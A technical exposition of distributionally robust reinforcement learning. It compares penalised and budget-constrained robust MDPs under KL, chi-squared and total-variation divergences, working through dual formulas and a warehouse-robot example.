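# Distributionally robust reinforcement learning with f-divergences: penalising model error versus bounding it

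## The problem of a wrong environment model and two ways to guard against it

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning seeks decision rules that still work when the environment differs somewhat from the model used to develop them. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves a decision rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator or against a model fitted to recorded data, and the rule is then used in a different environment. The model's probabilities are never exactly right. Robust methods therefore choose a rule that performs well against an imaginary adversary, which changes the probabilities to do the most harm. An unrestricted adversary would make every plan worthless, so these methods restrain it in one of two ways. The constrained form sets a fixed limit on how far the probabilities may move, while the penalised form allows any change but applies a penalty to every departure from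 the model.

A delivery robot in a warehouse can reach the loading dock by two routes. In the simulator, the route along the edge of a platform succeeds nine times in ten, for a total reward of 10, and drops the robot off the edge one time in ten, for a total of 0, so it averages 9. A ramp round the back never fails but takes longer, so its total is 8.5. Training in the simulator therefore teaches the robot to take the edge. If the real floor is smoother than the simulated one and the robot slips off the edge one time in five, that route averages only 8, while the ramp still gives 8.5. The robot then keeps taking the worse route, although its training went as planned.

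Engineers call this mismatch the sim-to-real gap. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) warn that a policy learned in an idealised environment can fail catastrophically after even small changes in the dynamics. Estimating the probabilities from too few observations can cause the same problem, even without a simulator.

### Markov decision processes

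The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent takes an action $a$ in the current state $s$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to the next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. These probabilities together form the transition kernel. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

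To add up rewards over an endless future, the theory multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. The discounted total is the return, and the value of a policy is its expected return from a given starting state:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

Rewards usually lie between 0 and 1 by convention, so no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. Values also satisfy a recursive equation called the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

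$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')\Big]$$

Replacing the average over actions with a maximum makes the solution the best value any policy can reach. The value iteration algorithm finds this solution by starting from an arbitrary guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge.

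All of this assumes that $P$ is known. In robust theory, the nominal kernel $P_0$ is the kernel of the simulator or the fitted model, and the theory is about how well a policy would perform under other kernels near $P_0$.

### Measuring how far a kernel has moved

"Near" needs a yardstick, and the f-divergences are a family of them. Fix a state and an action, and let $P$ and $P_0$ be two distributions over the next state. For any convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$,

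$$D_f(P\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_{s'}P_0(s')\,f\!\left(\frac{P(s')}{P_0(s')}\right).$$

The ratio inside $f$ is the factor by which $s'$ has become likelier. Its average under $P_0$ is 1, and for a convex function the average of $f$ is never below $f$ of the average, so the divergence is never below $f(1)=0$. It is zero when the two distributions agree. Three choices of $f$ dominate the literature: Kullback–Leibler (KL), chi-squared ($\chi^2$) and total variation (TV). For the robot's edge route, where the nominal chance of a slip is 0.1, they give these numbers:

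| Divergence | $f(t)$ | Slip rises to 0.2 | Slip becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $t\log t$ | 0.044 | 2.30 |
| $\chi^2$ | $(t-1)^2$ | 0.111 | 9 |
| TV | $\lvert t-1\rvert/2$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The divergences use different scales, with no fixed conversion between them. Chen and colleagues quote a standard inequality, $2\,\mathrm{TV}^2\le \mathrm{KL}\le\chi^2$, but it only orders them. A limit of 0.1 lets the slip probability rise to 0.20 under TV, about 0.195 under $\chi^2$ and about 0.257 under KL. A statement such as "robust up to 0.1" therefore means little unless one knows the divergence.

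### The two objectives

In the constrained form a number $\rho$, the budget, caps the divergence at every state and action. The kernels that respect the cap make up the ambiguity set $\mathcal P_\rho$, and a constrained robust MDP judges a policy by its worst return over that set:

$$V^{\pi}_{\rho}(s)=\inf_{P\in\mathcal P_\rho}\mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],$$

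$$\mathcal P_\rho=\big\{P:\ D_f\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\rho\ \text{ for all } s,a\big\}.$$

Here $\inf$ is the lowest attainable value, and $\mathbb E_{\pi,P}$ averages over trajectories whose actions come from $\pi$ and whose next states come from $P$. The kernel that attains the minimum is the worst-case kernel. The designer looks for the policy with the highest $V^\pi_\rho$. The constraint limits the adversary's choice of kernel but not the designer's choice of policy.

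The penalised form drops the ambiguity set, lets $P$ range over all kernels, and adds a payment to the sum. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation*, write it as

$$V^{\pi}_{\lambda}(s)=\inf_{P}\ \mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\gamma\,D_f\big(P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\,\|\,P_0(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

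The penalty weight $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of divergence. This penalty is added to the total that the adversary tries to minimise, so divergence works against the adversary. The extra $\gamma$ beside $\lambda$ appears because the penalty is applied on arrival in the next state and is therefore discounted by one step. Papers that work with a fixed number of steps and no discounting leave it out.

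Since divergence is dimensionless, $\lambda$ has units of reward. If every reward is multiplied by ten, $\lambda$ must also be multiplied by ten to keep the adversary's behaviour the same, whereas $\rho$ can stay unchanged. The adversary gets stronger as $\rho$ increases and weaker as $\lambda$ increases. Setting $\rho=0$ or letting $\lambda \to \infty$ recovers the ordinary MDP.

In the junction example, let KL be the divergence and set $\rho=0.044$. The adversary raises the slip probability to 0.2, which lowers the edge's score to 8, so the robot takes the ramp, which scores 8.5. Under the penalised form with $\lambda\approx12.3$, the adversary chooses the same slip probability, because raising it further would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the expected return. The penalty of about 0.55 is added to the edge's score, which becomes 8.55, so the robot now takes the edge. The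 two forms therefore lead to different decisions even though the worst-case slip probability is the same. The penalised score also includes 0.55 that the robot would never receive in a real warehouse.

The constrained objective is a special case of the penalised one. In *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, Zhang, Hu and Li (2023) allow any penalty function of the two kernels, and a function that is zero within the budget and infinite outside it recovers the hard constraint. They recommend a softer penalty when the ambiguity set cannot be specified explicitly.

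The robust choice can depend on whether the adversary may assign probability to next states that $P_0$ rules out. KL and $\chi^2$ become infinite if $P$ gives such a state any probability, so the adversary can only reweight outcomes that the nominal model already contains. Yang and colleagues extend this rule to every f-divergence, including TV. Chen and colleagues instead define TV as the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $P_0$ assign to any event, which stays finite. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also exempts TV from the rule. For example, the robot never falls off the ramp in the simulator. If the TV adversary may give falling a positive probability, a budget of 0.1 lowers the ramp's value to 7.65, below the edge's 8, so the robust choice is the edge. Otherwise, the ramp keeps its value of 8.5 and is the robust choice.

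### Rectangularity: what the adversary may choose separately

Each objective contains a minimum over whole kernels, which specify a next-state distribution for every state and action. Rectangularity is the assumption that this choice splits into smaller independent ones. In the most common version, $(s,a)$-rectangularity, the adversary chooses the distribution at each state–action pair independently. Both objectives above have this property, since the budget and the penalty each apply pair by pair. Under the weaker $s$-rectangularity, choices are independent only across states, and a joint limit may link the distributions for different actions in the same state. When all actions in a state share one budget, the adversary has to divide it among them, and a randomised policy can benefit from this. Under $(s,a)$-rectangularity, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

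*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains the benefit of a rectangular ambiguity set by considering the adversary's problem when the policy is fixed. The adversary moves through the same states, its action in each state is to choose the transition distributions out of that state, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. If the ambiguity set is rectangular, this problem is itself an MDP, so the Bellman equation and value iteration apply to it.

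Without rectangularity, the best policy may need to randomise and may depend on how the process starts. Grand-Clément gives an example in which a single number $p$ governs the transitions out of two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$. The worst case is $p=1$ from $s_0$ and $p=0$ from $s_1$. If a coin toss decides which state the process starts in, $p$ cannot take both values, and the best policy takes advantage of this by randomising in $s_1$. If the process always starts in $s_1$, the best policy is deterministic there.

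Even evaluating one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The proof in the same notes builds a robust MDP on a network with a reward at only one node, and the adversary tries to keep the process away from that node for as long as possible. The adversary must choose a kernel whose rows and columns all sum to one, so its choice at one node restricts its choices at others. It can reduce the return to $1/(1-\gamma^{n})$, where $n$ is the number of nodes, exactly when the network contains a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every node once. Deciding whether a network contains such a cycle is NP-hard.

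Rectangularity buys its convenience with some realism. A smooth floor is smooth everywhere, yet a rectangular adversary may make the wheels slip at the platform edge and grip perfectly wherever grip would hurt. Tang, Liu and Xu (2025), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization*, object that this can produce overly conservative policies, especially when there are many states and actions. Most of the theory accepts the cost, because the adversary's minimisation can then move inside the Bellman equation. The resulting one-step update is the robust Bellman operator. For the constrained form it is

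$$(\mathcal T_\rho V)(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\inf_{D_f(P\|P_0)\le\rho}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')\Big\},$$

and for the penalised form

$$(\mathcal T_\lambda V)(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\inf_{P}\Big[\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')+\lambda D_f(P\|P_0)\Big]\Big\},$$

where $P$ and $P_0$ now stand for the distributions at the single pair $(s,a)$.

### Where the two forms come from

The constrained form is older in this field. Grand-Clément dates robust MDPs back to a 1973 paper by Jay Satia and Roy Lave. The subject became active only in the mid-2000s, after Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published the robust version of dynamic programming in 2005. They assumed the nominal kernel was fully known. Most work on learning a robust policy from samples came after 2020.

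The penalty approach was developed in economics and operations research. In economics, Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control theory to decision makers who distrust their own model, and penalised the imagined adversary for relative entropy, also called KL divergence. They later debated with Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider whether such preferences are consistent over time. In operations research, Aharon Ben-Tal, Dimitris Bertsimas and David Brown proposed a "soft robust" model of optimisation in 2010, and Zhang and colleagues take the word "soft" from that literature.

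Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the penalty in 2023. Yang and colleagues used it because they wanted to solve the adversary's problem by stochastic gradient steps, one sampled transition at a time. The penalty keeps the gradients bounded, whereas under a hard constraint they can grow without bound and the convergence guarantee fails. Zhang and colleagues studied the KL version with a fixed dataset at about the same time. In 2024, Kishan Panaganti and colleagues studied general f-divergences, also with fixed data. Tang and colleagues report that Panaganti's group also developed an algorithm for TV that combines old data with new interaction.

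Terminology varies between papers. Panaganti's group uses the term "robust φ-regularised MDPs". *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) abbreviates constrained and regularised robust MDPs as CRMDPs and RRMDPs. Most authors say "uncertainty set", while *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) calls the same thing an "ambiguity set". The budget is often called a "radius" or "uncertainty level", but *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it a "robustness budget". The table converts the symbols to $\rho$ and $\lambda$.

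| Work | Constrained form | Penalised form | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | constrained robust MDP, $\rho$ | penalised robust MDP, $\lambda$ | none |
| Zhang and colleagues | robust MDP, $\epsilon$ | soft robust MDP, $\beta$ | $\rho=\epsilon$, $\lambda=1/\beta$ |
| He and colleagues | CRMDP, $\rho$ | RRMDP, $\beta$ | $\lambda=\beta$ |
| Tang and colleagues | DRMDP | RRMDP, $\lambda$ | none |
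| Chen and colleagues | distributionally robust MDP, $\sigma$ | – | $\rho=\sigma$ |
| *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* | robust MDP, $\delta$ | – | $\rho=\delta$ |

The letter $\beta$ is the one to watch. A larger $\beta$ means a stronger adversary in Zhang's paper and a weaker one in He's.

### Other constraints and penalties with similar names

A constrained MDP (CMDP) is a different problem from a CRMDP. It has a second score beside the reward, such as battery charge or safety, and the policy must keep that score above a threshold. It doesn't need an adversary. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) combines the two ideas, with a separate utility function and a ball of kernels around the nominal model. A "robust CMDP" of this kind differs from a CRMDP because it also constrains the policy.

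The penalised form also has a name similar to that of the regularised MDP, which penalises the policy itself. Many popular algorithms reward a policy for keeping its actions random (an entropy bonus) or penalise it for departing from a reference policy, often in KL divergence. The formulas look similar, but these penalties use distributions over actions, whereas robust MDPs compare distributions over next states. Penalising the policy does give a kind of robustness. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets both the entropy and the KL versions as protection against a wrong reward function. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, prove a general result of this type and stress that a penalty on the policy alone protects against uncertain rewards but not against uncertain transition probabilities.

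They then ask what penalty would cover the transitions as well. Their ambiguity set is a ball in an ordinary norm, with radius $\alpha^r$ for the rewards and $\alpha^P$ for the kernel in each state. For a fixed policy, they show that the adversary's minimisation has a closed form, and that the robust Bellman update equals the nominal one minus

$$\|\pi_s\|\,\big(\alpha^r+\gamma\,\alpha^P\|V\|\big),$$

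where $\pi_s$ is the vector of action probabilities in state $s$. The deduction depends on the policy and also on the value function, hence "twice regularised". This is a constraint on the model rewritten as a penalty, but a penalty of another kind from $\lambda D_f$. In a penalised robust MDP the adversary pays and still has to solve its problem at every step. Here the policy pays and the adversary has vanished from the computation. On a five-by-five grid, evaluating one policy took 0.02 seconds this way, against 54.8 seconds with the minimisation left in.

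The convergence proof for the shortcut requires $\alpha^P$ to be below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ states, which is about 0.002 for 25 states and $\gamma=0.99$. The ball also does not force the altered probabilities to sum to one, so the formula deducts something even when every next state has the same value and no valid change of kernel could do harm. A norm ball is generally not an f-divergence ball, but the two families overlap at TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

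## What the adversary does in a single step under each divergence

The robust Bellman operators leave the adversary with a small problem at each state–action pair. The next-state values $V(s')$ are fixed, and the adversary chooses only the distribution $P$ over next states. Write $\mathbb E_0$ and $\mathrm{Var}_0$ for the mean and variance under $P_0$. The penalised and constrained problems are then

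$$R_\lambda(V)=\inf_P\big\{\mathbb E_P[V]+\lambda D_f(P\|P_0)\big\},\qquad C_\rho(V)=\inf_{D_f(P\|P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[V].$$

At the platform edge in the warehouse example, $V$ is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so its mean and variance are both 9. Because there are two outcomes, the adversary chooses only the slip probability $q$.

The penalised adversary may choose any distribution, but the penalty limits how far it moves from $P_0$. Keeping $P_0$ incurs no penalty and yields the mean, so the adversary departs from it only if $\lambda D_f$ is smaller than the resulting drop in expected value. That drop is at most $\mathbb E_0[V]-V_{\min}$, where $V_{\min}$ is the lowest next-state value, so the chosen divergence is at most $(\mathbb E_0[V]-V_{\min})/\lambda$, or 1.8 for the edge at $\lambda=5$. Tang and colleagues use a looser version of this bound, with the largest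 value in the numerator, to identify the kernels that matter in their analysis.

### Reducing the problem to one or two numbers

Minimising over $P$ directly involves one unknown per next state. Lagrange multipliers reduce this to one or two unknowns, however many states there are.

Let $g(s')=P(s')/P_0(s')$ be the factor by which each next state has become likelier. Then $\mathbb E_P[V]=\mathbb E_0[gV]$ and $D_f(P\|P_0)=\mathbb E_0[f(g)]$, and $P$ sums to one exactly when $\mathbb E_0[g]=1$. Attaching a multiplier $\eta$ to this last condition gives

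$$\mathcal L(g,\eta)=\mathbb E_0\big[gV+\lambda f(g)\big]+\eta\big(1-\mathbb E_0[g]\big)=\eta-\mathbb E_0\big[g(\eta-V)-\lambda f(g)\big].$$

For a fixed $\eta$, each ratio $g(s')$ appears only in its own term, so the minimisation splits into a separate problem for each state. Each of these has the same solution in terms of the convex conjugate of $f$,

$$f^*(y)=\sup_{t\ge0}\{yt-f(t)\}.$$

The largest value of $g(\eta-V)-\lambda f(g)$ over $g\ge0$ is $\lambda f^*\big((\eta-V)/\lambda\big)$. Maximising over $\eta$ then gives the penalised dual:

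$$R_\lambda(V)=\sup_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\lambda\,\mathbb E_0\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\eta-V}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The constrained problem has a second condition, $D_f\le\rho$, and so a second multiplier. This one multiplies $D_f-\rho$ and enters exactly where the penalty weight stood, so it can keep the name $\lambda$:

$$C_\rho(V)=\sup_{\lambda\ge0,\ \eta}\Big\{\eta-\lambda\rho-\lambda\,\mathbb E_0\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\eta-V}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\}=\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{R_\lambda(V)-\lambda\rho\big\}.$$

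At $\lambda=0$ the expression is defined as its limit. The duals equal the original minima because both problems are convex and, for $\rho>0$, $P_0$ lies strictly inside the budget. Yang and colleagues use both forms. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) states the constrained form and cites *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) for the proof.

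In the penalised problem the designer fixes $\lambda$ once, whereas in the constrained problem the maximisation determines $\lambda$, generally with a different value at each state–action pair. The rest of the calculation depends on $f^*$. Tang and colleagues warn that for some divergences the conjugate has kinks or too little curvature, which makes the search over $\eta$ hard to do accurately, and they recommend treating each divergence separately.

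### KL: exponential reweighting

For $f(t)=t\log t$ the conjugate is $f^*(y)=e^{y-1}$. Setting the derivative of the penalised dual to zero gives $\eta=\lambda-\lambda\log\mathbb E_0[e^{-V/\lambda}]$. Substituting this back removes $\eta$ altogether:

$$R_\lambda(V)=-\lambda\log\mathbb E_0\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big],\qquad P^*(s')=\frac{P_0(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}}{\mathbb E_0\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]}.$$

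The worst-case kernel $P^*$ is the nominal one reweighted by $e^{-V/\lambda}$. If one next state is worth $\Delta$ less than another, the odds between them shift by a factor $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$ towards the worse one. At the edge with $\lambda=5$, the factor is $e^{2}\approx7.39$. The nominal odds of a slip are 1 to 9, the new odds are 7.39 to 9, and $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.451. The value is

$$-5\log\big(0.9\,e^{-2}+0.1\big)\approx7.53,$$

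made up of an expected return of 5.49 and a penalty of 2.04.

An exponential factor is never zero, so the penalised KL adversary never removes an outcome, however small $\lambda$ is. At $\lambda=0.1$ the edge is still worth 0.23 rather than 0. When $\lambda$ is large compared with the spread of $V$, the value is close to $\mathbb E_0[V]-\mathrm{Var}_0(V)/(2\lambda)$. At $\lambda=50$ this approximation gives 8.91 against an exact 8.905, but at $\lambda=5$ it gives 8.1, which is more than half a point too high.

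The constrained value has no closed form, but only one variable remains:

$$C_\rho(V)=\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb E_0\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

He et al. search for $\lambda$ only between 0 and $V_{\max}/\rho$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. Above that limit, $\lambda\rho$ is larger than the first term can be, so the expression is negative, while the true answer is never negative if rewards are non-negative. For the edge with $\rho=0.1$, the search runs from 0 to 100 and returns 7.43.

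A hard budget, unlike a penalty, can reach a size beyond which increasing it changes nothing. Putting all the probability on a single next state with nominal probability $p$ gives a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$, which is 2.30 for the slip. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, take $p$ to be the smallest positive probability anywhere in the nominal kernel. They prove that once $\rho$ reaches $\log(1/p)$, the task becomes "worst-path" reinforcement learning, in which the designer maximises the return of the worst trajectory that $P_0$ allows.

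The same effect undermines a common technical assumption. When the budget is large enough to make the lowest-valued outcome certain, the best $\lambda$ in the dual is zero, but Ghosh and colleagues assume that it always stays above some positive floor. Tang and colleagues object to assumptions of this kind because they are hard to check in practice. We can check this one in the two-outcome case, where it holds only when $\rho$ is below 2.30. In a real problem, the threshold depends on the nominal probabilities at every state and action, which are usually unknown, so the objection seems fair.

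### χ²: mean minus variance, up to a point

For $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ the best ratio is $g=1+(\eta-V)/(2\lambda)$ wherever this is non-negative. If that holds at every next state, the dual is a quadratic in $\eta$ with its maximum at $\eta=\mathbb E_0[V]$, and

$$R_\lambda(V)=\mathbb E_0[V]-\frac{\mathrm{Var}_0(V)}{4\lambda},\qquad P^*(s')=P_0(s')\Big(1-\frac{V(s')-\mathbb E_0[V]}{2\lambda}\Big).$$

The reweighting is now linear in $V$ instead of exponential. At the edge with $\lambda=5$, the slip probability becomes $0.1\times(1+9/10)=0.19$. The expected return is 8.1, the penalty is 0.45, and the value is $9-9/20=8.55$.

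For the constrained value, subtract $\lambda\rho$ and maximise over $\lambda$. The maximum lies at $\lambda=\tfrac12\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_0(V)/\rho}$, where the two deductions are equal, and

$$C_\rho(V)=\mathbb E_0[V]-\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_0(V)}.$$

With $\rho=0.1$ this is $9-\sqrt{0.9}\approx8.05$. The penalty deducts a multiple of the variance, while the budget deducts a multiple of the standard deviation. Doubling every value therefore quadruples the deduction under a fixed penalty weight but only doubles it under a fixed budget.

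Both formulas fail when the linear reweighting would make a probability negative. This happens first for the best next state, when $\lambda$ falls below $(V_{\max}-\mathbb E_0[V])/2$, where $V_{\max}$ is now the highest value among the possible next states. For the edge, this threshold is 0.5. At $\lambda=0.1$, the formula gives $-13.5$, although no outcome is worth less than 0. The true value is 0.9, because the adversary makes the slip certain, so the return is 0 and the penalty is $0.1\times9$.

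Tang and colleagues give a version that holds everywhere. They replace $V$ by $[V]_c=\min\{V,c\}$ and search for the best clipping level $c$ between the lowest and highest values:

$$R_\lambda(V)=\sup_{c}\Big\{\mathbb E_0[V]_c-\frac{1}{4\lambda}\mathrm{Var}_0[V]_c\Big\}.$$

Clipping works because a next state's value stops mattering once the state has lost all its probability. At $\lambda=0.25$, the best clipping level for the edge is $c=5$, which gives $4.5-2.25=2.25$. At $\lambda=5$, the best level is the maximum, 10, so nothing is clipped and the simple formula applies again.

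The lower limit on $\lambda$ is much higher for a rare prize than for a rare accident. With the odds swapped, $V=10$ has probability 0.1 and $V=0$ has probability 0.9. The variance is still 9, but the prize lies 9 above the mean, so the simple formula now needs $\lambda\ge4.5$. At $\lambda=2$ it gives $-0.125$, while the true value is 0.22. "Mean minus variance" is therefore less trustworthy in tasks where reward is scarce and comes all at once.

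The constrained form needs the same repair, with $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_0[V]_c}$ as the deduction. He and colleagues prove an equivalent result that subtracts a separate non-negative number from each state's value. Ghosh and colleagues cite that proof but print a different formula, whose leading term is $\mathbb E_0[(V-\eta)_+]$, where $(x)_+=\max(x,0)$. At $\eta=0$ their expression equals the nominal mean regardless of the budget, so it cannot be right as printed, and the clipped form is safer to implement.

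### TV: all or nothing

For $f(t)=|t-1|/2$, moving an amount $m$ of probability from one next state to another costs exactly $m$. This makes the adversary's problem simple enough to solve by inspection. The best destination is always the worst next state. Moving one unit of probability there from $s'$ lowers the expected value by $V(s')-V_{\min}$ and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, so the adversary empties every state worth more than $V_{\min}+\lambda$ and leaves the others alone. An emptied state ends up contributing $V_{\min}$ plus the penalty $\lambda$ per unit of its nominal probability. Hence

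$$R_\lambda(V)=\mathbb E_0\big[\min\{V,\ V_{\min}+\lambda\}\big].$$

The dual gives the same answer. The TV conjugate is infinite above $\tfrac12$, so $\eta$ can be at most $V_{\min}+\lambda/2$, and the dual increases with $\eta$ up to that limit. The penalised value is therefore the ordinary average of the values after capping them at $V_{\min}+\lambda$.

At the edge with $\lambda=5$, the cap is 5, so the value is $0.9\times5=4.5$. The adversary makes the slip certain, and the expected return under the worst-case kernel is 0, so all of the 4.5 comes from the penalty.

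Under TV, the adversary's behaviour changes abruptly at $\lambda=10$. Below 10 it makes the slip certain, above 10 it does nothing, and at exactly 10 every slip probability from 0.1 to 1 is equally good for it. The value is still continuous in $\lambda$, at 8.91 for $\lambda=9.9$ and 9 from $\lambda=10$ onwards. KL and $\chi^2$ behave differently because of the shape of $f$ near 1. Raising the slip probability from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers the expected return by 0.1. At $\lambda=5$, the penalty for this first step is only 0.003 under KL and 0.006 under $\chi^2$, because both functions are flat at 1. Small departures add almost no penalty, so these adversaries always move a little unless all the values are equal. Under TV the penalty is 0.05 for the first step and for each further step of the same size, so if the first step benefits the adversary, the rest do too.

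A finite $\lambda$ can therefore switch off robustness completely under TV, but never under KL or $\chi^2$. He and colleagues use this to get a non-robust baseline for one experiment, running their penalised TV algorithm with $\lambda=10{,}000$. The task lasted three steps with rewards of at most 1, so $\lambda=3$ would have been enough.

Under a budget the adversary stops when it has moved $\rho$. It takes that probability from the best states first and gives it to the worst:

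$$C_\rho(V)=\sup_{\eta}\Big\{\mathbb E_0\big[\min\{V,\eta\}\big]-\rho\,(\eta-V_{\min})_+\Big\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the value of the last state from which the adversary removes probability. At the edge with $\rho=0.1$ this is 10, and the value is $9-0.1\times10=8$. In practice there is no need to search for $\eta$. He and colleagues sort the next states by value, add probability $\rho$ to the lowest-valued end and subtract it from the highest-valued end. They report that this kept the training time of the constrained TV method close to that of the penalised one.

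TV budgets can differ by a factor of two between papers because of how TV is defined. Ghosh et al. use $f(t)=|t-1|$ without the factor of 1/2 used here, so their budget of 0.2 is 0.1 in this report. He et al. found that an earlier TV formula was wrong by exactly this factor because it had been copied from a result for the other convention.

### The same settings rank the divergences differently

The table gives the edge's worst case at $\lambda=5$ and, in the last column, its value under a budget of 0.1.

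| Divergence | Slip probability, $\lambda=5$ | Expected return | Penalty | Penalised value | Value at $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.451 | 5.49 | 2.04 | 7.53 | 7.43 |
| $\chi^2$ | 0.19 | 8.10 | 0.45 | 8.55 | 8.05 |
| TV | 1 | 0 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 8.00 |

KL is harsher than $\chi^2$ in general, in both the penalised and the bounded form. KL divergence never exceeds $\chi^2$, so the same departure incurs a smaller penalty and more departures fit within the same budget. TV has no fixed place in the order. Compared with the other two, it is larger for small departures and smaller for large ones, such as making a slip certain. A penalised adversary can choose the large departure, and TV is then by far the harshest of the three. A budget of 0.1 rules that departure out, and TV falls between KL and $\chi^2$.

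The choice of divergence can also change the robot's decision. The ramp round the back is worth 8.5 with certainty. With $\lambda=5$, the robot takes the edge under $\chi^2$, where the edge is worth 8.55, but takes the ramp under KL. A value of $\lambda$ that worked well with one divergence is therefore no guide to the right value for another, even though $\lambda$ has units of reward in every case.

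### A divergence for which neither parameter matters

One choice of $f$ makes the penalised and constrained forms identical. Take a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and let $f(t)$ be 0 for $t\le1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond. This $f$ is convex with $f(1)=0, and the resulting divergence is always either zero or infinite. Under both forms, the adversary can multiply the probability of any next state by up to $1/\alpha$ without penalty, but cannot exceed that factor.

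The conjugate is $f^*(y)=(y)_+/\alpha$. In the penalised dual, the $\lambda$ outside the average cancels the $\lambda$ inside:

$$R_\lambda(V)=\sup_\eta\Big\{\eta-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E_0\big[(\eta-V)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

The constrained dual has an extra term $-\lambda\rho$, which vanishes in the maximisation as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Both forms therefore equal the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, for every $\lambda>0$ and every finite $\rho\ge0$. At the edge with $\alpha=0.2$, the worst fifth of outcomes is half slips and half successes, so the CVaR is 5. The adversary's strength depends only on $\alpha$, a parameter of the divergence.

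Definitions in this literature often exclude functions $f$ that are infinite at some positive arguments. He et al., for example, require $f$ to be finite at every positive argument. But such functions show that $\lambda$ and $\rho$ control robustness only together with the shape of $f$. A designer who mainly wants to limit how much likelier any outcome may become can set $f$ to infinity above that limit.

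### Next states that the nominal model rules out

KL and $\chi^2$ bar the adversary from next states to which $P_0$ gives zero probability, while TV need not, because of how fast each $f$ grows. If such a state is given a tiny nominal probability $\varepsilon$ and the adversary raises it to $m$, the state contributes $\varepsilon f(m/\varepsilon)$ to the divergence. This is $m\log(m/\varepsilon)$ under KL and $(m-\varepsilon)^2/\varepsilon$ under $\chi^2$, and both grow without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. Under TV the contribution tends to $m/2$, and taking the same probability away from other states adds another $m/2$. The total is $m$, the same as for moving that much probability to a state the model allows.

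Yang et al. bar the adversary from these states even under TV. This choice determines what $V_{\min}$ means in the TV formulas. If the adversary may move to any state, $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value in the entire state space. Otherwise, it is the lowest value among the next states that $P_0$ allows. Tang et al. and He et al. both define f-divergences only for distributions that assign zero probability wherever $P_0$ does, but they take $V_{\min}$ over all states for TV, so their formulas describe an adversary that can move to any state.

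The freer adversary lowers the ramp's value from 8.5 to 5 under the penalty with $\lambda=5$, but only to 7.65 under a budget of 0.1.

The freer adversary appeals to a designer who fears events that the simulator leaves out, such as oil on the ramp. But a single disastrous state anywhere in the problem lowers the cap for every state and action, including those from which the disaster is physically impossible. With $V_{\min}=0$ and $\lambda=5$, the penalised TV operator treats next states worth 6, 8.5 and 10 as equally good.

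He et al. use the adversary's freedom to put probability on states that $P_0$ rules out. They study problems with "fail-states", which yield no reward and have no exit, and prove that under a TV budget the worst-case kernel never makes any other state more likely than it was under $P_0$. Their proof moves probability to an arbitrary fail-state. If the adversary were limited to transitions that $P_0$ allows, it couldn't do this wherever $P_0$ gives failure zero probability, and it would shift probability to the worst ordinary state instead.

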